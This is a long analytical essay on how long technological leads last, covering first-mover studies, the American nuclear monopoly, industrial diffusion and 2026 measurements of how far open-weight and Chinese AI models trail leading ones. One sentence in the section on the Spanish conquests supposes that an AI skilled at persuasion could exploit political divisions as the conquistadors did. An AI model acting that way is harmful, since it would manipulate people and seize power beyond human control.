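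Lieberman and Montgomery (1998), in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*, report that Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon examined 90 tests from 22 studies to see how four questionable choices affected the results. The choices were measuring success by market share, picking favourable industries, ignoring companies' other strengths, and leaving out failures. A test with none of these choices had an 8 per cent chance of finding that pioneers did better, compared with 99 per cent for a test with all four. Leaving out failures had no significant effect of its own. This last result doesn't contradict Golder and Tellis, because VanderWerf and Mahon looked at whether a test found an advantage, not how large it was.

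The better evidence still shows some advantage. Money market funds are very easy to copy, yet the first funds of their kind had an average market share of 29 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the second and 6 per cent for the third. Another study found that pioneers earned higher profits for about 12 to 14 years, then lower profits because their costs were higher. Lieberman concluded in 2026 that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", although being first is better in some circumstances.

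### Companies that stay ahead

Companies can lead a market for a long time, even if they weren't the first to enter it. In 1983 the magazine *Advertising Age* found that 19 of 25 brands that had led their markets in 1923 were still in first place. But when Golder and Tellis traced the origins of 12 of these markets, only one of the long-lived leaders, Crisco shortening, had also been the pioneer. ARF's *Key elements of long term market leadership* summarizes a later study by Golder and two colleagues, which covered 125 categories between 1921 and 2010. Half of the leading brands in that study lost their position within 12 to 52 years, depending on the period and type of product, and those that lost it almost never got it back.

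Most of the brands on the 1923 list sold things like soap, flour and biscuits, which change slowly. Pioneers do worse where technology moves faster. In Golder and Tellis's sample, 67 per cent of pioneers in durable goods such as computers and cameras failed, compared with 28 per cent in non-durable goods. European mobile operators that had gained from being early with second-generation networks lost their advantages in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. Lieberman writes in his encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage* that taking scarce resources early "seldom confers a large advantage in practice", which is a reason for caution about leads that depend on buying up chips.

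Samsung is an important exception. It pioneered several generations of computer memory chips, a fast-moving technology. At the start of each generation, it had most of the market and could charge high prices, and it invested the profits in developing the next one. Leading AI developers hope to do something similar with revenue and compute. Askell and colleagues also cite theoretical work suggesting that research races with no finish line tend to leave one company entrenched in the lead. The company record therefore gives little support to the idea that being first is enough, but a company may be able to keep its lead by continually reinvesting.

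### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 16 July 1945, when it tested its first bomb, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. This is the closest historical case to the AI lead that people fear, because one country alone had a weapon that could destroy cities and knew that a hostile rival wanted it too.

In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Gordin describes how forecasts made at the time for a Soviet atomic bomb ranged from two years to never.

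| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not before 1970 |
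| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | September 1948 | Mid-1953 most likely, mid-1950 at the earliest |

According to a CIA history, the agency last repeated its mid-1953 estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

People with more access to secrets tended to expect a longer monopoly. Groves knew, as most other forecasters didn't, that the United States and its partners controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. He also had a low opinion of Soviet industry. Gordin thinks Groves was right about the obstacles, because the shortage of uranium and the damage to Soviet industry slowed the project most. But Groves didn't expect Stalin to force an impoverished country to put the bomb ahead of nearly everything else, and uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful once people searched for it.

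Other forecasters came closer, partly by luck. "Five years" was a popular answer in both 1945 and 1948, but some people meant the time until a working reactor, while others meant a first test or a usable stockpile.

### What the spies contributed

The Soviet Union had several well-placed agents inside the Manhattan Project. None of the American estimates explicitly took them into account, because the spying was secret, and Groves, who knew most about it, seems not to have considered it. The first Soviet bomb may have been very similar to Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki.

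However, stolen designs couldn't supply uranium or the factories to process it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb about four years after Hiroshima, even though its physicists had begun work during the war. The whole Manhattan Project took three and a half years, and Gordin notes that no country has built a bomb faster. Later countries knew that a bomb was possible and sometimes had much of the design, but they still had to repeat the slow industrial work.

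### Why the United States didn't stop the Soviet bomb

For most of its nuclear monopoly, the United States had too few bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter, gives the American stockpile as 2 warheads in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports that the armed forces thought they would need about 400. When President Truman learned the true size of the stockpile in 1947, someone in the room recalled that he "looked grim and gray".

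Delivering the bombs was also difficult. Until mid-1948, only about 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them, and these had to fly from bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one weapon. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack in which no crew hit its target. Half the practice runs missed by more than 10,100 feet, about three kilometres, which was too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to destroy the target.

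The Soviet army had an estimated 175 divisions and could have nearly doubled that number within a month. American intelligence thought these forces could overrun continental Europe in about six months, and some analysts thought two. American war plans therefore began with a retreat, followed by a slow bombing campaign. Planners didn't expect bombing alone to win the war. The United States would still have had to raise a large army to retake Europe or threaten Russia directly.

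There were political obstacles too. Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread among American planners, but that its supporters were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful national ideal. Truman hoped for a time that countries might agree on international control of nuclear weapons, and he kept the bombs out of military hands in peacetime. The long forecasts probably also mattered, because an official who expected the monopoly to last until 1953 had little reason to see 1949 as the last chance to act.

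The monopoly did bring the United States some influence. Stalin dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew his troops from Iran and backed away from demands on Turkey. The monopoly did not deter him from cutting off the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin in June 1948, but when American and British aircraft supplied the city, he accepted defeat rather than risk a war. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes this caution partly to fear of American bombs, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence of how that fear affected Soviet decisions over Berlin.

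The American nuclear stockpile grew thirteenfold in the last two years of the monopoly, so the United States was only starting to turn its lead into a large arsenal when the monopoly ended.

### Britain's machines and Ding's diffusion thesis

Britain had much longer to benefit from its lead in the Industrial Revolution. It tried to keep its technology at home by restricting the emigration of skilled workers until 1824 and the export of many kinds of machinery until 1843. These laws worked poorly, and Kokotajlo recalls that spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Samuel Slater, a young English mill supervisor, memorized the design of cotton-spinning machines and sailed to the United States in 1789. Within about a year he had the machines running in Rhode Island. By 1900 the United States was manufacturing more than Britain.

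Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a country rises more by spreading a new technology throughout its economy than by inventing it. Schneider and Mittelsteadt summarize his cases in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*. American mechanics and new technical schools such as MIT helped the United States exploit British inventions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemical discoveries, but the United States trained more chemical engineers, who applied European discoveries across many industries. A century later, the United States outcompeted Japan in information technology by training and attracting more hardware and software engineers.

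This process is slow. Ding writes that more than five decades passed between the key inventions in electricity and a significant change in manufacturing productivity. Factories had to retrain their workers and change their layouts, and power companies needed steam turbines to generate electricity centrally. In that time, a country that hadn't made the inventions could still overtake the one that had.

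The three cases are weaker evidence than they appear, because the United States won in all of them. It also had a huge home market, abundant resources and many skilled immigrants, so adoption may not have made the difference. The case of Japan doesn't separate adoption from invention, since Americans had invented the transistor and the microprocessor. Ding's thesis helps explain why inventors often fail to stay ahead, but it doesn't prove as well that adoption alone decides which country stays ahead.

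Ding's thesis supports Anthropic's point that a country such as China could make up for less intelligent models with faster adoption. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. This is evidence of the developers' aims, but it doesn't show that Chinese firms already get more out of AI. Testing Ding's thesis would require comparing the share of firms in each country that use AI in their main work, then checking whether their output per worker had risen. Counting users isn't enough, because a firm can use AI without applying it to its main work, just as a factory in 1900 could have electric lamps in every room and still run its machines from a steam engine.

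Ding's thesis also has limited application to an intelligence explosion. It depends on adoption by millions of workers and thousands of firms, whereas a developer that uses AI mainly to build better AI doesn't need anyone else to adopt it. Wide adoption would matter again once the developer wanted factories, weapons or income from the results.

### Leads that have lasted for decades

A few producers have kept control of some technologies even though many rivals wanted them. For example, a few Western companies have dominated the market for large airliner engines since the early decades of jet travel. China has spent heavily on its own aircraft industry, but when its C919 airliner entered service in 2023, it used engines from a French-American company.

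Schneider and Mittelsteadt explain this by the difference between manufacturing and software. Chinese companies have struggled to turn blueprints into a working commercial jet, because the drawings leave out much of what engineers need to know about production methods. They have competed with anyone in the world in software and chip design, where engineers can build directly on published work. Algorithms are closer to software, so Schneider and Mittelsteadt expected any American lead in them to be "fleeting at best".

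Lithography machines, which print the patterns on computer chips, combine optics, lasers and precision mechanics from many specialist suppliers. ASML became the largest seller of them in the early 2000s and still leads. Governments have strengthened that position by restricting its exports to China.

Yet leads in the same industry have also ended. Lieberman and Montgomery cite research by Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark on earlier generations of lithography equipment, which found that when a new generation required a different enough design, established companies struggled because their existing skills got in the way. Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor found that pioneers of a new generation also failed when the masks and light-sensitive coatings their machines needed, which other companies made, weren't ready.

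A technology that is very hard to copy denies followers the easier way of catching up, but even then its leader isn't protected from a change of method. A follower that can't copy ASML's machines has to build up a comparable network of suppliers or find a different way to print chips, and either could take many years. The US nuclear monopoly was shorter because the Soviet Union could copy the design, found its own uranium and was willing to spend almost any amount on the rest.

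### Conquests that outlasted the lead

A short lead can have permanent effects if the leader uses it to take over the follower. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with around 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men. Spain ruled most of both empires for nearly three centuries, long after steel swords, horses and early guns had stopped being a Spanish advantage.

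The Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas are the strongest historical evidence that a modest technological edge can be decisive, though the edge was only part of the explanation. Cortés had many thousands of local allies who wanted to overthrow the Aztecs, and smallpox killed a large part of the population during the war. Pizarro arrived just as the Incas were finishing a civil war. Superior weapons helped small forces survive long enough to exploit these divisions. An AI that was unusually good at persuasion or political strategy might find similar divisions to exploit, so it is only partly reassuring that technology wasn't sufficient in these cases.

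Kokotajlo argues that by 1910 any of the great powers could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers hadn't resisted. Several countries were always close to the technological frontier, and they kept each other in check. The countries that lost their independence were mostly far behind it. If this pattern holds for AI, the leader's closest rival may be safer than the many countries with no advanced AI of their own, and the leader could be only a few months ahead of China but very far ahead of everybody else.

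### Where the analogy with AI breaks

An AI lead combines model weights, which are easy to copy, with chips, which are among the hardest products in the world to make. History therefore suggests that a lead in models should be short and a lead in chip production should be long. A follower with stolen weights but few chips would resemble the Soviet Union in 1945, which had a good bomb design but too little uranium.

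AI could also become useful much faster than nuclear weapons did. The United States needed four years to accumulate 170 bombs, but an AI developer can run many copies of a new model as soon as training ends, on chips it already owns. That makes a lead of months more valuable in AI than an equally long lead in nuclear weapons, at least for work such as research and hacking that needs no new factories.

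The start and end of an AI lead will be harder to identify than those of the American nuclear monopoly. A nuclear test is unmistakable, and the United States had a basic detection network running by the spring of 1949, just in time to notice the Soviet one. AGI has no equivalent event. Forecasters in the 1940s got the date of the Soviet test wrong by years, even though, as Gordin points out, their task was easier than predicting AGI is now, because they were watching one rival and already knew every detail of the technology.

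The largest difference is that AI could do AI research, so a lead could help the leader advance faster. Samsung's reinvested profits were a mild version of this feedback. If AI made all progress ten times faster, including the follower's copying, a monopoly like the four-year nuclear one would last about five months. If the tenfold speedup applied only to the leader's research, and the follower still took four years to reach the leader's starting point, the leader would by then have made 40 years of progress at the old pace.

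## Measured gaps between leaders and followers

Measurements published in 2026 mostly put followers in AI between two and ten months behind the leaders. Much of that range comes from differences in method, and some from comparing different leaders and followers. A lead in AI is easier to observe than the American lead over the Soviet bomb project was in the 1940s, when American officials had to guess its size, because AI developers release new models every few weeks and anyone with access can give them the same tests.

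### How to compute a lag

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as maths problems or software bugs to fix, and an index combines several benchmarks into one score. A follower's lag is the time since a leading model first reached the follower's score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) measures how many days the main open-weight releases since May 2024 lagged behind closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The best of these releases in December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. The first publicly available closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December, the 64-day lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had been released.

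A lag grows by one day every day until a follower releases something better. Moonshot's previous flagship, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out, which Moonshot had planned for 27 July. If no other open-weight model beat it before K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, the lag had grown to 195 days by the time K3.1 Pro cut it to 64. The lag would then have averaged 145 days over those 100 days, compared with 95 and 64 on the two release days. Studies that measure lags only on release days therefore understate the average lag.

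The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro to users on 23 October, 12 days before it published the weights. With the earlier date, the lag was only 52 days.

Raschka used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes this index as an estimate based on item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together, from the record of which models solved which tasks. In the simplest version, a model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

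*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, which is necessary because models soon get nearly everything right on older benchmarks.

Analysts also report gaps in score, which are harder to interpret because a percentage gap depends on where the scale's zero is set. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's annual AI Index had found the best American and Chinese models 2.7 per cent apart. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI scored the leading model at 161.3 points on its own index and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at 152.7, a difference of about 5 per cent. Epoch AI found that the best models gain about 14 points a year, so that difference represents about seven months of progress.

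### Generous and strict rules for catching up

Every score has some error, so an analyst has to decide when a follower has caught up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent leading model that was not significantly better. To test this, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. The open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5 per cent of those recalculations.

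Under this rule, open-weight models were four months behind on average. The average rose to six months if they had to score strictly higher than the model they were catching. The average gap in score was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Four months is a low estimate because the rule resolves uncertainty in the follower's favor.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average gap of 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch calls this three months and describes the newer gap as slightly larger, but the change is well within the margin of error of the earlier estimate. The earlier analysis also averaged the gap over levels of capability, while the newer one averaged it over days.

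Whether there was a gap at all can depend on the rule used to measure it. By Raschka's count, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released in July 2024. On Epoch's index, it scored 128 and the leading closed model scored 130. That difference is too small to be significant, so Epoch treats the gap as closed until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, based its own estimate of the lag on task lengths instead of index points. For Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published in September, it used METR's measurements of the longest tasks that models complete half of the time, where a task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. Closed models managed tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones did, and their task length was doubling every 5.5 months. The lag is the time closed models take to grow by a factor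 of 1.74:

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla also estimated that open models were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software and calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, so the trend deserves less trust than the lag.

### Public and private tests

The largest disagreements are about which tests to use. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model. DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models about two months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found almost the same gap, 2.2 months, using Artificial Analysis's main index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put V4 Pro about eight months behind and compared it to OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025.

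In CAISI's results, V4 Pro almost matched OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, on public maths and science tests. The extra months come from its much lower scores on a cybersecurity test and on two tests whose tasks are not public.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Maths competition (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |
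| Abstract reasoning, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting software in another language, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |

Across all the tests, the difference in ability gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of success. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

CAISI is not neutral, since its parent agency, NIST, describes it as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI. But it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. Epoch's index also gives V4 Pro nearly the same score as GPT-5, 149.7 against 150. A more important weakness is that V4 Pro may not have been China's best model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored 151.4 on Epoch's index. The two Chinese models' scores are only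 one generation of leading models apart, but by the strict rule K2.6 was about five months behind and V4 Pro eight and a half.

A wider comparison of 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, found the same pattern. It set score levels on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured the time from the first closed model crossing a level to the first open-weight model doing so. In 2026, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. These estimates come from about 110 crossings, and some of the benchmarks called private had been partly exposed.

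Developers can train a model on problems very like those in a public test, which raises its score without making it equally good at other work. Closed developers do this too, so the difference between public and private results suggests only that open developers gain more from it. Some of that difference may come from how the models are hosted. Testers who want to keep private questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should.

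In October 2026, Artificial Analysis changed its main index, partly to deal with this problem. It announced that private data would make up most of the index for the first time (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Private tests count for 60 per cent of the new score, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. If open models do worse on private tests, the revision will widen the measured gap even when the models stay the same. Gaps measured before the change therefore can't safely be compared with gaps measured after it.

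### Open models and Chinese models

Most of these measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. People often read them as comparisons of China with the United States, because Chinese companies now make most of the best open-weight models. The two comparisons differed more when Meta's Llama models were the best open-weight models, but they are still not the same. Some strong Chinese models, including several of Alibaba's, are closed. The best American open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models by Raschka's measure, almost twice Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag.

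Epoch AI also compared the United States and China directly. Every model that led its index from 2023 until the analysis was American, and Chinese models were an average of seven months behind, with a range of four to 14 months. That average includes the period before mid-2024, when Chinese models were much further behind the leaders than the best open-weight models were.

| Source | Follower and leader | Lag |
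|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to October 2025 | Open and closed | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open and closed | 4 months, or 6 by the strict rule |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Open and closed | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, late 2026 | Open and closed | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
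| Epoch AI, since 2023 | China and the United States | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | China and the United States | 8 months |

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how quickly opinion can go beyond what these numbers support. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the newest American models in a test of website coding by the evaluator Arena. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that K3 came within three points of the leader, Claude Fable 5, on its index, at about a third of the cost per task. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, concluded that K3 had overturned the conventional view of a six-to-eight-month gap.

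By mid-September K3 had dropped from third place on the index to ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). American companies had released better models. Both rankings were accurate, but a ranking shows how many models are ahead, not how far ahead they are. When several leading models are close together, a follower can gain or lose many places in a few weeks.

K3 was also much weaker in some fields than its general ranking suggested. British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the release. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The most capable models took full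 control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. A lag in hacking matters more to the forecast than a lag in website design, because hacking is one of the few areas where a lead could quickly become power over a rival.

Yet K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the best models. No open-weight model had come as close a few months earlier. The British institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

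### One American laboratory and another

No single American company has kept a lead as long as the country has. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index for 352 days from March 2023. Another 17 models had taken first place by June 2026, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks.

Companies stay ahead somewhat longer than their models do, because a company can replace its own leading model with a newer one. OpenAI led for 194 days, 96 with o1-mini and 98 with o1, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook it in March 2025. Epoch counts even the smallest increase in score as a change of leader. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro was at 161.3 points and Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, which is practically a tie. If Epoch counted only significant changes, several models would have led for longer.

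The company in first place on Artificial Analysis's index changed at least twice between August and November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led on 6 August (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first on 28 October, although only selected users could try it. By 17 November, less than three weeks later, Anthropic was ahead again with Claude Fable 5.2.

Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index twice in this period, in early September and on 27 October, the day before it announced Gemini 4 Carbon's first place. Part of the change between August and October may therefore come from new questions. The change from Google back to Anthropic is better evidence because it happened on a single version of the index.

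These results matter for the arrival step of the forecast. If superintelligence had appeared at a random moment in the past two years, it would almost certainly have appeared first in the United States, but two or three companies there would have been within weeks or a few months of each other. A government could combine these companies' models and chips to use the full national lead. Without that, the leading company would have only its own lead, which is much shorter than the country's.

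### What the scores miss

Testers can't rank a model they can't access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and Epoch's table lists an early version of it without a score. The first comparable public model, Fable 5, came out on 9 June. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research company SemiAnalysis, estimates that about 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and Fable's release, assuming that training ended in mid-February. If a follower released its model as soon as training ended and the leader waited 114 days, a measured lag of four months would mean a real lag of nearly eight.

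Followers also hold models back, though probably not for as long. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, so the real gap was already larger than the measured one in 2023. Hidden models affect the size of the measured lag more than its trend, unless leaders start keeping their models private for longer. A leader that used its best model only for its own research would appear to outsiders to have stopped improving.

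Benchmarks also differ from the work people want done. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, yet their company still prefers Fable for its daily work. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, argues that the leading American companies know better which abilities matter to users, and that an average can hide a much worse result on one test. Mozilla gives an example in which models had to find several facts scattered through about a million tokens (pieces of words) of text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89 per cent of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41 per cent. On professional tasks that Mozilla also cites, Fable 5 was 92 rating points ahead of K3. On the usual scale for such ratings, graders would prefer Fable's work about 63 per cent of the time.

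Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. If a job has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish about 61 per cent of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time will finish about 36 per cent. A test of single steps would show the two models only one percentage point apart.

Price favours the follower. CAISI compared V4 Pro's costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it tested that was similar in both ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, by as much as 53 per cent. For a company or an army that needs many copies of a good enough model, a lower price may matter more than greater ability. Price comparisons can also mislead when one model uses more tokens than another. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, points out that Moonshot reported K3's results at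 maximum effort, where it typically used many more tokens than the American models did on similar tests.

Private tests, unreleased models and unreliable performance all suggest that the true lag is longer than the public scores show. No measure of lag includes price, which is a separate advantage. For general ability, a gap of six to nine months between the best closed and open models fits the evidence for 2026 better than the two or three months measured on release days.

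### Is the lag shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues make the clearest case that followers are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. In the second era, which began with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, open models took 8.5 months. In the third, which began with agents that can carry out long tasks, the open model Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with every era.

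The halving depends on which model is used as the starting point. Cloutier and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their benchmarks, and open models needed six months to pass it. Using that figure, the gap fell from 8.5 months to six, which is a much weaker trend, and three eras are too few to establish one. The method also measures how soon followers reach the first model of an era, and by then the leaders have released several better ones. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new leading model every 51 days on average in the third era, compared with every 213 days in the first.

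Other analysts reach different conclusions from much of the same history. yaroslavvb found that the gap narrowed from 9.8 months in December 2024 to 3.4 months in June 2026. The comparison of 17 benchmarks found that it was smallest in January 2025 and had grown since. The two starting points are only about four weeks apart. DeepSeek released its V3 model in late December 2024 and its much better reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, and a trend that starts from V3 looks very different from one that starts from R1. Raschka's figures show no steady direction either:

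| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |

In *Prediction*, Jamie Dborin extrapolated the narrowing trend to predict that an open-weight model would match the best closed ones on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

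In February 2026, Lambert thought that the gap was holding steady at about six months and that every impressive new open model led people to believe otherwise. Later evidence mostly supports this. The gap has widened and narrowed with individual releases, and changes in the tests could explain most of the apparent trends. The gap probably hasn't grown much since early 2025, and some evidence, such as the British institute's estimate, suggests it has shrunk.

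### What a steady lag means for the forecast

A lag that stays at six months is evidence that a lead in AI doesn't automatically grow. For years, American developers have had far more compute than their followers and more users to learn from. If those advantages compounded strongly, the lag should have lengthened by now. Epoch's results suggest that the gap in capability didn't grow much either. It averaged 7 points up to October 2025 and 8 points in early 2026, with overlapping margins of error.

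But followers haven't closed the gap. Chinese models have never led Epoch's index, and every open-weight model that has come close to the leading models has fallen further behind again within months. Anyone who expects diffusion to erase leads completely also has to explain why followers can stay so close for so long without overtaking the leaders.

Whether a constant lag is dangerous depends on how much progress happens during it. Mowshowitz thought Kimi K3 was probably six months behind. He wrote that the lag had shortened in months but that "the months are denser now", meaning that more progress happens in each one.

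There are signs of this in Raschka's data. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and Fable 5.1 followed 12 weeks later. If each scored about the same as the open model that later matched it, the leaders gained 14 points between the two releases. Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks after Fable 5.1 and scored about 31 points more. A single large step could be chance, and points may not be equally hard to gain at every level of the scale. Still, the best open-weight model in early December was 31 points behind, even though it lagged by only three months.

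Lag measurements would also be slow to show that a leader had begun to pull away. Suppose a leader and a follower each gain one unit of capability a month, with the follower six months behind. The leader then jumps to three units a month while the follower's pace stays the same. For the next six months, the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached before the change, so its lag stays at six months while the gap in capability grows from 6 units to 18. The lag then begins to lengthen, reaching ten months a year after the change.

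Amodei dates the recent acceleration in AI progress to about the summer of 2026. With a six-month lag, followers would reach that summer's capabilities around the turn of the year, so the measurements up to December 2026 show how well followers kept up with leaders that still depended mainly on human researchers. They don't yet rule out the wider lags that some forecasters expect from automated research. The first good test will be how long open-weight models take to match Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. At a six-month lag, they would do so by about May 2027.

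## How capabilities reach followers: copying, leaks, theft and independent discovery

Despite having far fewer chips, Chinese and open-weight developers have stayed roughly six to nine months behind the best American models. They do much of the work themselves, but they also learn from the leaders by training on their models' answers, reading what they publish, obtaining leaked or stolen files, and hiring people who know the methods. A leader can close some of these routes much more easily than others, so how long a lead lasts depends partly on which routes followers use most.

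### How a student model learns from a teacher

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token and then choosing one. In 2015 Google researchers worked out how to train a small "student" model to match the probabilities of a larger "teacher". The student adjusts its weights to reduce

*L* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the teacher gives to token *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the student's. If the teacher gives "doctor" 70 per cent, "nurse" 20 per cent and "surgeon" 10 per cent, the student learns about all three words from a single example.

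Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to a model don't reveal these probabilities. A rival therefore can't use the original technique, and instead collects the teacher's text and trains the student to predict it. "Doctor" then appears in about seven of every ten examples and "nurse" in two, and with enough text the student learns much the same probabilities.

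Copying a capability takes fewer attempts than discovering it because the developer of the model being copied, called the teacher, has already worked through the failures. A model that learns by trial and error needs successes to learn from. If it solves a kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, it needs about 1,000 attempts to produce one good example. A teacher that solves half of these problems produces one every two attempts.

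In its January 2025 paper on R1, its first major reasoning model, DeepSeek compared two ways of training an open-weight Alibaba model with 32 billion weights. A copy trained by large-scale trial and error scored 47 per cent on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, while one trained on R1's written solutions scored 72.6 per cent.

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026) said that a follower can use distillation to speed up or skip parts of its own training, but not to steal an entire model. Toner runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

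Lambert adds that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Generating these attempts takes most of the computing, and another model's attempts can't replace them. Distillation gives the student a much better starting point for this stage, but the follower still needs the chips and engineers to do it. Distillation is also unreliable, since researchers have often seen a student get worse after training on a particular teacher's outputs.

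A model distilled from another can occasionally surpass it. Lambert thinks Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from early versions of Opus. He considers it unlikely, but not impossible, that Chinese developers will pass the American frontier this way.

### What American companies and agencies alleged in 2026

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1. In February 2026 it told a US House committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work, according to a memo described in the Taipei Times (2026).

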